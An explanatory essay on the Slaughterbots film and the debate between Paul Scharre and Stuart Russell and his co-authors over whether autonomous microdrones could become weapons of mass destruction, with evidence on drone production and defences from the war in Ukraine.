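# The Slaughterbots debate: Paul Scharre against Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark on autonomous drone weapons

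## The film and the three articles

*Slaughterbots* is a short film about small drones that hunt and kill people without a human pilot. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns for a treaty against such weapons, released it in November 2017, as governments met in Geneva to discuss them. Almost six weeks later Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who had led the Pentagon working group behind US policy on autonomy in weapons, attacked the film in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who conceived the film, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in the same magazine, and Scharre then wrote a second article. They argued about whether cheap drones that choose their own targets could kill on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction, and whether a treaty would help prevent this.

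### What the film shows

The film lasts 7 minutes and 47 seconds and begins as a product launch. The chief executive of a fictional arms company, StratoEnergetics, shows a live audience a quadcopter that fits in the palm of his hand. It carries a camera, face-recognition software and a small shaped charge, an explosive built to direct its force one way. The drone does some tricks, then flies at a mannequin and blasts open its skull. The executive tells the audience that nuclear weapons are obsolete, that a $25 million order buys enough drones to kill half a city, and that nobody can stop them.

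Drones then break through windows, fly into the US Senate and kill senators on only one side of the aisle. Weaver (2017) singles out this scene in *'Slaughterbots' and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems*. Other drones kill students in several countries, including hundreds at the University of Edinburgh. The audience never learns who sent the drones.

Russell appears at the end for about forty seconds. He says the film shows the results of "integrating and miniaturizing technologies that we already have". He grants that artificial intelligence could do enormous good, even in defence, but says that letting machines choose to kill people would be "devastating to our security and freedom". Common Dreams (2017) quoted his last line, a warning that "the window to act is closing fast".

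The drones in the film are computer-generated, including the one in the executive's hand, as Russell told Crowder (2017) in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

### Why Russell made it, and how people took it

Russell had been working against autonomous weapons since 2013, but by his own account most of that work had failed to get its message across. He had given talks, helped write an open letter that thousands of AI researchers signed, and led a delegation of scientists to the White House. In 2015 he addressed the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva and decide by consensus.

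Russell changed his approach because of a meeting at West Point in 2016, which he describes in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. A senior US defence official said that he had listened carefully to the objections, and that his experts had assured him there was no risk of accidentally creating Skynet, the machine intelligence that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Russell had never claimed there was. He was worried that one person could launch as many of these weapons as they could afford, since none of them needs its own operator. Russell concluded that if a senior official had misunderstood this argument, probably nobody else had understood it either.

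So he wrote a one-page treatment for a film. Writers and filmmakers at Space Digital, a production company in Manchester, reworked the script, keeping little of his treatment, and came up with the chief executive's sales pitch. FLI paid for the production. Russell (2022) noted with some pleasure that stills from *Slaughterbots* had begun to replace pictures of Terminators in news stories about autonomous weapons.

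Russell showed the film in Geneva on 13 November 2017, the day after it went up on YouTube. He showed it at a side event of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, during a CCW meeting that 86 countries attended. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), the campaign's own record of the fortnight, credits the film with much of the press coverage. The film had over two million views online when Scharre wrote about it in December, and more than 70 million across several platforms by the end of 2018, according to *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020). When the Future of Life Institute released a sequel in 2021, its *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021) also mentioned awards at Cannes.

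Viewers disagreed about how soon the weapons in the film could exist. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the product launch was real. The Russian ambassador in Geneva angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction, and said that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Commentators also disagreed. On 28 November Weaver, a computer security researcher who also ran a small drone company, wrote that the threat was already real, but he thought autonomous weapons were inevitable and wanted governments to fund research into defences. On the same day *The Conversation* published a piece on the film that Portside carries under the heading "Overactive Imagination Risks Panic and Distress".

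### Autonomous weapons, piloted drones and swarms

Much of the quarrel turns on words that ordinary speech runs together, "drone" above all.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It needs neither malice nor consciousness to do so. Russell compares it to a chess program. People write the program and start it, but it picks the moves, often in positions its programmers have never seen. Similarly, an autonomous weapon acts on camera images that the person who launched it did not have at the time. Russell's example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish multicopter the size of a dinner plate that can carry three pounds of explosive. He reads a 2021 UN report as evidence that Kargu drones hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020.

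Some anti-missile systems also fire without waiting for a person. Russell leaves them out of his case because they shoot at missiles, and he is concerned with autonomous weapons designed to attack people.

People steer a remotely piloted drone and decide what it attacks. Human Rights Watch (2017) pointed out a few days before the Geneva meeting that the armed drones then in use worked this way. *Moving Targets*, an article on drone terrorism, describes grenade-dropping quadcopters in the war in Ukraine that work the same way. Russell told Crowder that American officials got very upset when anyone called autonomous weapons "drones", because they did not want their remotely piloted aircraft included in the treaty talks. The film's makers went through ten or fifteen other names before they settled on "slaughterbots".

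A swarm is a group of drones that communicate with one another and change their behaviour accordingly. Kallenborn distinguishes swarms from "drones en masse", in which many drones fly at once but people coordinate them or program their routes in advance. His example of a swarm is a US Department of Defense test of 103 unarmed microdrones (drones small enough to fit in the palm of a hand) that made decisions collectively. He dates the test to January 2017, while Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* dates it to 2016.

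The film's weapons are autonomous microdrones that operate as a swarm. In one scene, heavier drones blast holes through walls so the others can get inside. A critic can accept the small size, the autonomy or the swarming individually and still doubt the combination.

### The five authors

Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Defense Department's working group on autonomy in weapons from 2009 to 2012. The resulting policy, Directive 3000.09, requires weapon systems to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". He was director of the technology and national security programme at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, when he wrote about the film. His book on autonomous weapons, *Army of None*, came out in 2018.

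On the other side of the debate, Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on artificial intelligence that more than 1,500 universities use. He had also spent over a decade working on verification for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded FLI. *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017), FLI's announcement of the film, quotes him defending a ban. Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, also co-founded FLI, and Conn ran its media and outreach work.

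Both sides were already involved in the issue. Russell and his co-authors were defending a film that he had conceived and FLI had paid for, and the treaty it was meant to promote. Scharre had helped write the policy of a government that opposed such a treaty. His expertise was in how militaries buy, use and restrict weapons, and Russell's was in what the machines can do, which partly explains what each of them emphasized.

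### The exchange

Scharre's first article, "Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'" (the critique), appeared on 22 December 2017. He wrote of the film in the opening, "As a piece of propaganda, it works great" (reproduced in CNAS, *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'*, 2017), but he said it "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. He thought its production quality helped to hide its leaps of logic, and he called the future it depicted "very much science fiction". He also argued that a ban would not stop terrorists from building crude autonomous weapons.

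The critique finds four assumptions in the film, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes in full. In substance they are:

1. Governments will mass-produce lethal microdrones and use them as weapons of mass destruction.
2. No effective defence against lethal microdrones exists.
3. Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons out of the hands of terrorists.
4. Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

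Scharre's verdict was that these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

The list partly reflects Scharre's reading of the film. He says terrorists quickly get the drones, but Russell has always described the attacks as unattributed, so a government could be behind them. The third and fourth assumptions matter only if the killers are terrorists, while the first two matter whoever they are.

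Neither the film nor any of the three articles argues that engineers could not build the drone. Scharre and the Russian ambassador both used the phrase "science fiction", but they meant different things. The ambassador meant that the weapon was decades away. Scharre thought that the technology for turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons was already "too ubiquitous to stop". He considered it fictional that governments would build such weapons by the million, lose control of them and have no defence.

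Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark replied on 23 January 2018 with "Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'—A Response" (the reply), which answered the critique point by point. They maintained that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction, their term for weapons that a few people can launch in almost unlimited numbers. They wrote that Scharre's claim that a ban would be useless or worse was "inconsistent with the historical record", and that expecting an unregulated arms race in autonomous weapons to make people safer was "at best, wishful thinking".

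Scharre's second article, "Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons" (the rejoinder), followed on 1 February and had a different tone. In the opening, which CNAS reproduces under the same title (2018), he thanked the four for a thoughtful article and said he wanted to show readers where the two sides disagreed, not to go on arguing. Scharre (2018) conceded the general trend, predicting that non-state groups would carry out more and larger drone attacks, with more autonomy and eventually with swarming. He still thought such groups were unlikely to reach a scale at which their drones could reasonably be called "weapons of mass destruction". Relations stayed cordial enough for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) to interview him later for its podcast (*Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate*).

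In the rejoinder, Scharre also offers an explanation for the whole dispute. People can look at the same technology and "agree on what is technologically feasible", he wrote, yet disagree deeply about how it will play out. He thought such disagreements had as much to do with sociology, politics and the way institutions react as with science and engineering. This seems right about the drone itself. Russell had told Crowder that the weapon in the film needed a good engineering effort but no research breakthrough, and that a wartime crash programme might manage it in under two years. None of Scharre's four assumptions contradicts that. His explanation fits the dispute over defences less well, because whether a net or a jammer can stop a microdrone is an engineering question, and the two sides answered it differently. Their other disagreements were about people: what governments would choose to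 build, how well they would guard it, and what terrorists could do with it.

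## Does autonomy turn small drones into weapons of mass destruction?

Russell and his co-authors built the reply around an argument about numbers, which has three steps:

1. An autonomous weapon needs no individual supervisor.
2. So a shortage of people does not limit how many weapons an attacker can launch.
3. So a few people can kill very many.

They called scalability an "inescapable logical consequence of autonomy". In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021), Russell said, "When you have scalable death, you have a weapon of mass destruction." He compared autonomous weapons to Google, which answers billions of queries a day because it has a great many computers, not because it employs billions of people. Google can double the service by buying twice as many computers. In the same way, someone who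 now buys a handful of Kargu drones could buy a couple of hundred thousand.

### How much of this is logic

Autonomous weapons by definition need nobody to supervise each attack, but it follows less clearly that they can be used in unlimited numbers. Autonomy removes one limit, the supply of pilots, but somebody still has to pay for, build, store, transport and launch the drones. Russell had heard that a large military drone needs up to 15 people to launch, recover, maintain and navigate it and to pick targets. Software that picks targets replaces only some of those people. A palm-sized drone needs fewer of the others mainly because it is small and cheap.

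Whether autonomous drones could kill on a mass scale depends on their production, cost and reliability, none of which follow from autonomy. South Korea's SGR-A1 gun turret can select and fire on people near the border with North Korea, but it cannot move. Kallenborn described landmines on the podcast as a very simple form of autonomy, since a mine responds to a physical stimulus and no person decides whom it kills. Mines are cheap and a few soldiers can lay many of them, yet governments do not normally class them as weapons of mass destruction. Unlike a mine, the drone in the film searches for people.

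So the phrase "inescapable logical consequence" is accurate for supervision but too strong for mass destruction. Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark did write only that autonomous weapons *could* become weapons of mass destruction, which is a reasonable claim about potential. Whether anyone realizes that potential is an empirical matter.

### Thirteen drones and ten thousand

A simple formula separates the part of the argument that is arithmetic from the part that is not:

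expected deaths = drones launched × share that reach and kill a target

The figures below are illustrative and assume that each drone kills at most one person, as in the film. The figure of 13 comes from an attack by crude drones on two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018. In 2020 this was the only real case of massed drones that Kallenborn could find. Russia said it had stopped all 13 without injuries. A rebel group said it had destroyed a missile launcher, but Kallenborn found no independent confirmation. Both he and Russell use the figure of 10,000 when they discuss a mass attack.

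| Share that reach and kill a target | Expected deaths, 13 drones | Expected deaths, 10,000 drones |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.5 | 5,000 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.13 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.013 | 10 |

If the same share of drones succeeds in both attacks, 10,000 drones kill about 770 times as many people as 13 drones. This is the point of the scalability argument, and it is correct. But the share can also fall, and if only about one drone in 1,500 succeeds, 10,000 drones kill no more people than 13 drones do when half of them succeed.

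The scalability argument is about how many drones an attacker can launch. Scharre's assumptions about mass production, leaks to terrorists and terrorists' ability to coordinate also concern that number, but his fourth, about defences, concerns the share of drones that succeed. The retired US general David Petraeus said that 90 per cent of drones "can be taken down" at present, according to The Sunday Times' *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus*. If that held for microdrones over a city, which nobody has tested, at most a tenth would succeed.

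The two factors also affect each other. Scharre gave one reason well before the film, in *Robots at War and the Quality of Quantity* (2015). Most defences can handle only so many threats at once, so a large enough salvo lets some "leakers" through. A bigger attack can therefore raise the share as well as the number. But identical drones can also fail in the same way. Kallenborn warned on the podcast that in a swarm of 10,000, one drone's mistake can spread to all the others. If an average of 1% of the drones kill someone, a swarm that size could cause 100 deaths in every attack, or none in 98 attacks out of 100 and 5,000 in each of the other two. A government planning for disasters would treat those cases very differently.

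### What counts as a weapon of mass destruction

Calling a weapon a weapon of mass destruction matters legally, because treaties forbid states to place such weapons on the seabed or in outer space, although they do not define the term. The label also affects public opinion. Kallenborn cites a 2012 *Washington Post* poll in which 17 per cent of Americans supported US military involvement in Syria, and 63 per cent said they would if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people.

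There is no agreed definition of a weapon of mass destruction. The researcher Seth Carus counted 20 definitions within the US government alone. Some list types of weapon, usually chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, which excludes drones. Others define the term by effect, which would include the airliners used in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Kallenborn therefore asks what distinguishes the traditional weapons from others, and tests drone swarms against three criteria.

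- **Degree of harm.** Swarms pass, because an attacker can add drones until the total exceeds any threshold. His example, though, is 10,000 drones carrying large bombs and missiles, which are a long way from the microdrones in the film.
- **Morality.** Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons kill civilians more or less unavoidably. A swarm under human control need not. An armed, fully autonomous swarm does qualify, he argues, because software cannot yet reliably tell soldiers from civilians, or a rifle from a rake.
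- **Method of action.** Swarms fail. They kill with bullets and explosives, whereas the traditional weapons work through disease, poison or radiation and call for special defences.

He concludes that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction and that other swarms are not. He has some connection to one side of the debate, since he thanks Russell for feedback on the study. He also told the Future of Life Institute that he had not found the counter-arguments in the *IEEE Spectrum* exchange very convincing.

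Kallenborn's moral argument does not fit the film very well. He objects that an autonomous swarm cannot discriminate, but the drones in the film kill senators from only one party. He allows an exception for "specific pre-defined targets", and a person whose photograph the drone carries is surely one of those. The film is frightening because the attacker can choose who dies. Kallenborn raises this worry elsewhere in the study, where he writes that some states might want swarms for genocide because ethnic markers are often visible, but he does not base his classification on that objection.

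He also doubts two things the film's plot relies on. He thinks swarms would be effective against crowds and infantry but poor for assassination, because the target would probably see a large swarm coming. He also thinks the attacker, whom nobody ever identifies in the film, would struggle to deny responsibility, especially if investigators recovered one of the drones.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on scale. Some of Kallenborn's critics say that only nuclear weapons should be called weapons of mass destruction, and he does not really dispute that swarms fall short of them. He guesses that a million drones could match the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but he cannot imagine a swarm matching the largest hydrogen bombs. With a share of 10%, the formula gives 100,000 deaths for a million drones, which is within the range he gives for Hiroshima.

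Russell argued that deaths are the wrong measure. An army could use a swarm to control a city the size of New York, he said, by killing a small fraction of its people as a demonstration and then staying in place, with every building intact. This plausibly explains why a government might want such a weapon, but it stretches the term "mass destruction", since almost nothing in the city would have been destroyed. The term fits a very large anti-personnel attack because of its death toll, though "mass assassination" would better describe the use of a weapon that picks its victims one at a time.

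### Could anyone build them in large numbers?

Engineers gave much the same answer as Russell soon after the film came out. Weaver wrote in Lawfare that a simple estimate showed such weapons "would not be difficult to mass-produce". Law in Action's *Killer Robotic Insects* quotes an account of military research on pocket-sized scouts. The next stage of that research was to make the robots cooperate, and the account includes the prediction that if they could, "someone, somewhere will do it".

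By 2021 Russell was more confident about the single drone. He had told the sceptical Russian ambassador that three good graduate students, perhaps with help from some robotics colleagues, could build one as a term project that would enter the UN building, find the ambassador and deliver a package to him. Russell was more cautious about large swarms. He knew of demonstrations with 50, 100 and perhaps 250 drones, mostly flying in formation, but of none in which 10,000 fought as a unit. Even so, he estimated that a crash programme would take two years to produce such a swarm, the same time he had estimated for the film's weapon.

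Kallenborn, writing for the Modern War Institute, took the rapid growth of civilian drone shows as a sign that large numbers of drones could be flown together. Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. But drones in a light show do not have to find people or overcome attempts to stop them, as drones in an attack would.

### Would governments want to?

Scharre's doubts about the first assumption, mass production by governments, can seem at odds with *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (2014), a report he had written for CNAS three years earlier. It urged the Pentagon to exploit swarms before others did, since much of the technology would be widely available. CNAS (2014) lists low-cost swarming aircraft among the things he wanted the department to investigate. The Nation (2024) called him "an early enthusiast of the concept".

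Scharre even made the reply's argument about pilots. In *Unleash the Swarm* (2015), he wrote that if militaries deployed cheap robots in large numbers, controlling each one remotely would be "cost-prohibitive in terms of personnel requirements". *Robots at War* adds that relatively few people could control many robots at once. To illustrate the advantage of greater numbers, he noted that the Allies were building over 167,000 planes a year by 1944, while the Axis was building just under 68,000.

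Still, the swarms Scharre described were a different weapon, meant to overwhelm ships, air bases and missile batteries. In one of his examples, small aircraft search the roads for mobile missiles and send the coordinates to people, who decide whether to attack. In *Commanding the Swarm* (2015), he imagined one person setting a swarm's goals while another approved the use of force. He could therefore expect governments to buy thousands of robots and, without contradicting himself, doubt that they would buy small explosive drones to kill civilians.

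However, the distinction between the two is less clear than the critique suggests. *Commanding the Swarm* also praises the Allied paratroopers scattered over Normandy and gives an example of an effective order: "run to the sounds of gunfire and shoot anyone not dressed like you". Scharre was drawing a lesson from human soldiers, but a robot that followed such an order would be an anti-personnel autonomous weapon. An army could buy such robots for ordinary military reasons and unintentionally acquire something that could serve as a weapon of mass destruction.

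Kallenborn's study gives reasons why armies might hesitate to use fully autonomous swarms. A coding error could turn a swarm on friendly troops, or a swarm could wander into a neutral country and start a crisis. But armies also have reasons to want autonomy, because people cannot direct very large numbers of drones in battle and a drone that needs no radio link is harder to jam. He judged the emergence of fully autonomous swarms "plausible", and the evidence in 2020 supported little more than that. Around the same time, a commenter on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* pointed out that three years after the film, nobody was publicly developing the drones it showed.

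### Millions of drones, most of them with pilots

Governments have since started making small armed drones in very large numbers. According to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had produced 1.5 million drones in the past year and needed many more. Schmidt (2025), who invests in companies that supply drones, wrote with a co-author that they had become the most important weapon on the battlefield in Ukraine. The Australian Army Research Centre now considers the ability to manufacture and adapt such systems quickly central to an army's effectiveness.

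The United States has been slower. In 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field autonomous systems in large numbers, and promised to answer China's mass "with mass of our own". The Nation (2023) doubted that industry could deliver in time. Two years later, the plan to deploy thousands of inexpensive drones had fallen short.

So half of the first assumption has come true, and Scharre's doubts about mass production now look wrong if read as doubts about quantity. But armies buy these drones to hit soldiers, vehicles and buildings, and people fly most of them. Schmidt and his co-author wrote that a unit's power now depends on how many skilled drone operators it has. Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark expected autonomy to remove that limit, but it was still in place in 2025. Petraeus expects operations on a "vastly greater scale" once that limit is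 gone, The Sunday Times reported.

In 2021 Russell, Aguirre, Tegmark and Emilia Javorsky of FLI wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* that lethal autonomous weapons already existed. Their claim holds if it means that companies sell such weapons. On the podcast Russell cited the Israeli Harpy, which can circle for up to six hours looking for something that matches its target description, then dive on it. He also cited the Kargu, whose maker advertised autonomous attack and face recognition.

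It is harder to establish that autonomous drones have been used than that they have been sold. Russell relies on a report on Libya in which UN investigators wrote that weapons such as the Kargu-2 could attack without a data link to an operator. They did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu that had selected its own target. The report is therefore stronger evidence that someone deployed a drone with this capability than that the drone attacked people autonomously. In either case, a few Kargus are autonomous weapons but not a scalable weapon of mass destruction.

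Autonomy has spread since then, but in small groups of drones. The Cipher Brief reported that Ukrainian forces had used one company's swarm software more than 100 times by 2025, usually with three to eight drones. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with more than 100 drones in an operation called Spider Web, which still relied heavily on human direction. Samuel Bendett, a specialist in Russian military technology, told the same outlet that the pieces of a true swarm existed but that "none of it has really come together yet". Choussat (2026) takes a more alarming view, arguing that most of the technology for a slaughterbot is already at the front, though some of it is in reconnaissance drones and some in semi-autonomous weapons.

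In an interview with 80,000 Hours in late 2025, Scharre said that Ukraine had tens of thousands of drones on the front lines, but that people controlled most of them remotely and the drones did not really cooperate. He thought a shift to swarm warfare would probably come over the next several decades. He argued that even 10,000 drones that each found their own targets would be very different from 10,000 that worked together.

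That is true on a battlefield, where the enemy moves and shoots back. It matters less for the reply's argument, which depends on autonomy and numbers but not cooperation. Scharre had written in 2015 that "a deluge is not a swarm," but a deluge might be enough against undefended people in a street. His forecast of several decades is for drones that cooperate, which are harder to build. The weapon that Russell fears most could arrive sooner, once somebody has given mass-produced drones software that reliably picks out people and has decided to launch them without pilots.

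## Can the drones be stopped, and could terrorists use them on a large scale?

Even if a government built the film's weapon by the million, the massacres in the film could happen only if defences also failed. If terrorists were the killers, they would also have to get the drones and be able to use them in large numbers. These are the other three assumptions Scharre identified, and he doubted all of them.

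### Chicken wire

The film's executive says that nobody can stop his drones. Scharre called this helplessness a "farce", according to Mind Matters. "Every military technology has a countermeasure," he wrote, and the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and ensnare small drones. He wrote that the drones in the film "could be defeated by something as simple as chicken wire". He had published a guide to defeating robotic swarms, *Counter-Swarm* (Scharre, 2015), more than two years before the film came out.

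In the film, heavier drones blast holes in walls to let the small ones in. Scharre's answer is layered defences, which put several different obstacles in a drone's way so that each catches some of what the others miss. Suppose, for illustration, that jammers, guns and nets each stop 70% of the drones that reach them. Together they would let through 2.7%, or 270 drones out of 10,000. This assumes that the layers fail independently. If the drones are immune to jamming, only the guns and nets still work, and 9%, or 900 drones, get through.

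Russell gave his view of defences on 5 December 2017, two and a half weeks before the critique appeared. Crowder asked him whether he believed the executive's boast or had written it as salesmanship. Russell answered that the executive would of course say that, but that he himself knew of no effective countermeasures, although the Defense Department had been looking for them for more than a decade. He said the US Navy had a laser that could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, but he did not expect it to work against a big swarm. He also said he knew nothing about classified research.

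Scharre was addressing whether a defence can exist, and he is surely right that one can. A wire mesh over a window would probably stop a palm-sized quadcopter, though it wouldn't protect people in the street outside.

### A base and a city

Crowder suggested that defenders could send up their own drones, as air forces send fighters after bombers. Russell thought this was possible, but said the defending drones would have to be in place beforehand "pretty much everywhere that someone might attack". He also disliked the idea of people carrying personal anti-swarm defences.

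I think the better argument against the chicken-wire remark is that an air base has a perimeter, guards and a budget, while civilians are spread over streets, schools and stations that nobody can close.

 

Suppose a city has 1,000 places where crowds gather, and a decent defence for each costs $1 million (both figures are invented). The defender has to spend $1 billion to protect them all, while the attacker needs only enough drones to overwhelm one. Cheaper interceptors lower the cost of each shot, but they do not reduce the number of places to defend.

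The sceptical commenter on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* was more hopeful about cities. The commenter argued that small drones have a short range and soon run out of energy, that most people are indoors or in vehicles at any moment, and that alarm would spread quickly by phone. If the threat became familiar, towns could put light coverings over pavements and people would spend more time inside. The post's writer replied that this assumed someone would pay for layers of defence at every soft target, and that living this way would be a heavy burden even if it worked. People do adapt to bombardment, but they would not yet have adapted when the first attack came.

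Armies also find layered defence difficult. Feely, writing for the Washington Institute, reports that military officials want to build on existing layered systems and do not expect any single solution to be enough. He quotes Kenneth McKenzie, a former head of US Central Command, who said that "the advantage will remain with the attacker" until the United States has a networked way to detect and defeat drones. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that thousands of drones and missiles arriving at once could force defenders to automate their defences. Countries have had air defences with an automated mode since the 1980s but have seldom used it, and in 2003 the American Patriot system was involved in several friendly-fire incidents. Such mistakes would be a serious worry over a city with its own air traffic.

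### What Ukraine's defences have stopped

The nearest thing to a test of these defences is the war in Ukraine, and it includes something very like chicken wire.

Near the front, Russian pilots hunt almost anything that moves with first-person-view (FPV) drones, which they steer through the drone's own camera. Ukrainian crews have hung nets over the roads to keep the drones out. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine makes its anti-drone road nets a national standard*, reported in October that the government had written the nets into its strategy for defensive lines through 2028. By November the nets covered more than 2,200 kilometres of road, after some nineteen months of work, according to the Ukrainian news agency УНН's report *На прифронтовых дорогах Украины обустроили более 2200 км антидроновой защиты* (2026). The government evidently thinks the nets are worth having, but the length of netting measures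 effort, not how many drones the nets stop or how many lives they save.

Jamming has been less successful. The newsletter Trench Art describes drones that trail an optical fibre back to the pilot, so there is no radio link to jam. A fully autonomous drone would not need a link to a pilot at all. Trench Art also describes a prototype device, tested in Ukraine, that is supposed to cut the fibres, though it is unclear whether it works. The newsletter concludes that "every measure has countermeasures". This is Scharre's maxim, but applied to defences as well, which is awkward for his argument.

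Ukrainian forces neutralised more than 43,000 tactical drones in October 2026, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). The ministry does not say how many drones Russia launched, so the success rate cannot be calculated from this figure.

Interception rates do exist for the larger, long-range drones that Russia sends deep into Ukraine, chiefly the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that dives on its target and explodes. These rates all come from the Ukrainian military. Russia launched more than 1,900 Shaheds, similar drones and decoys between 22 and 28 November 2026, and Ukraine shot down or jammed about 83% of them, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*,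 breaks this average down into 77% for the newer jet-powered Shaheds, 255 of which were not shot down, and 91% for the other types.

The figures for the jets also move about a good deal:

- On 30 September the air force reported 84%, a record, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026).
- In October a third of them evaded interception, as Katola (2026), in *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds*, reported.
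- In early December the rate was about 80%, according to Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*.

The fall in October was probably smaller than it seems, because a record will look better than a monthly average. Still, a faster engine was enough to open a gap in Ukraine's defences that it has not closed. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes the year as one in which Russia escalated its attacks and Ukraine developed interceptor drones in response. The defence ministry counted 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds intercepted in October. If that was two-thirds of the total, roughly 1,300 got through. Mykhailo Drapatyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, called even the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation".

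These rates may not carry over to the film's microdrones. Defenders have time to find a Shahed because it travels a long way, but they would have very little time to find a microdrone released nearby. However, each microdrone does less damage, killing one person where a Shahed can wreck part of a building. If defenders did stop 83% of the 10,000 microdrones in the earlier example, 1,700 would still get through.

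Russian strikes killed 534 civilians in October 2026, according to a headline on h.ua. The figure covers every kind of weapon. Ukraine intercepted over 7,100 Shaheds, similar drones and decoys that month, so Russia must have launched at least that many. Even if drones had caused all 534 deaths, that would be at most one death for every 13 launched. Launching thousands of drones therefore does not necessarily kill as many people as a weapon of mass destruction would. But Shaheds are not designed to search for individual people, and Ukrainians have had nearly five years to learn when to take shelter. A city at peace could suffer many more deaths if it were attacked by drones that did search for people.

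Judging by the evidence from Ukraine, the executive's boast is false, but Scharre was too confident. Ukraine's defences usually stop most of the large drones, but they are very expensive, and the country has organised itself around stopping drones.

### The attack on the Russian air bases

Even a guarded base can be surprised. In Operation Spider Web in June 2025, Ukraine smuggled 117 drones close to Russian air bases before launching them. Schneier (2025), in *The Ramifications of Ukraine's Drone Attack*, compared the drones' estimated cost of $300 each, about $35,000 in all, with $7 billion worth of bombers and other aircraft. The ratio is 200,000 to one, but it is very rough because it leaves out the cost of planning the operation and getting the drones into position, and the $7 billion is not an independent count of the damage.

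The attack matters here mainly because it was a surprise. Russia is a police state at war, and its bases had guards and fences, but nobody was watching the direction the attack came from. A defence that works well once it is switched on is not much use against a surprise attack. One reader replied to Schneier that armoured hangars would have protected the bombers and are not especially expensive. If so, Russia had an affordable barrier available, much as Scharre would have predicted, but had not built it.

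This attack is good evidence that surprise can defeat a defender. It does little to show that a terrorist group could do the same, because the government that carried it out had the time and organisation for a long secret operation.

### Could terrorists get the weapons?

Scharre thought governments could largely keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists. He did not think they could do the same with converted hobby drones, just as they cannot keep terrorists from driving cars into crowds.

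The two claims are compatible as long as military drones differ from converted hobby drones. In Ukraine the difference has shrunk, because some of the armies' drones are little more than armed quadcopters. When a weapon costs a few hundred dollars and factories make millions of them, a few hundred missing ones are much harder to notice than a missing missile. The software is even harder to guard, because a thief can copy it without removing anything.

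Armies can still obtain far more of these drones than terrorist groups can. The commenter argued in 2020 that an order for hundreds of thousands of autonomous killing machines is a major industrial undertaking, which no non-state group could manage, and that it was unrealistic to suppose an army would build them and then lose them to terrorists. The post's writer replied that arms companies would sell them too, as Chinese and Turkish firms already sold drones in many conflict regions, and that weapons do leak from states to other groups, citing examples such as transfers from Syria to Hezbollah.

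Russell's proposals also focus on large quantities. He told Crowder that manufacturers should check who their customers are and report large orders, as chemical companies must when somebody orders 500 tons of a precursor for chemical weapons. He liked the idea of kill switches and software that keeps a drone inside the country where it was sold, though he granted that people can defeat any such measure. Controls like these might catch an order for 50,000 drones but would probably miss a dozen bought in a shop, the case Scharre thought hopeless.

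Scharre's distinction still holds, but it is now mostly between large and small numbers of weapons, where it used to be between two kinds of weapon. His third assumption therefore depends on how well governments and companies keep track of very cheap goods, and there is less reason to be confident that they can track these than that they can track missiles.

### Thirteen drones, and Scharre's forecast

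Autonomy adds little to small attacks. Russell told Crowder that anyone with only a few dozen drones "may as well have human pilots", who for now do the job better. Autonomy becomes necessary for attacks with tens of thousands of drones. A terrorist group would therefore need drones in industrial numbers before the film's technology let it do much that it couldn't already do.

In his rejoinder, Scharre describes two recent small attacks as "saturation attacks." One used 13 homemade drones in Syria, which is a small number for that term, and the other used three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker in the Red Sea.

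Scharre forecast that drone attacks would become more frequent, larger and more autonomous, and would eventually involve swarms, but would stop short of mass destruction. He gave no dates or threshold, so the forecast is hard to prove wrong.

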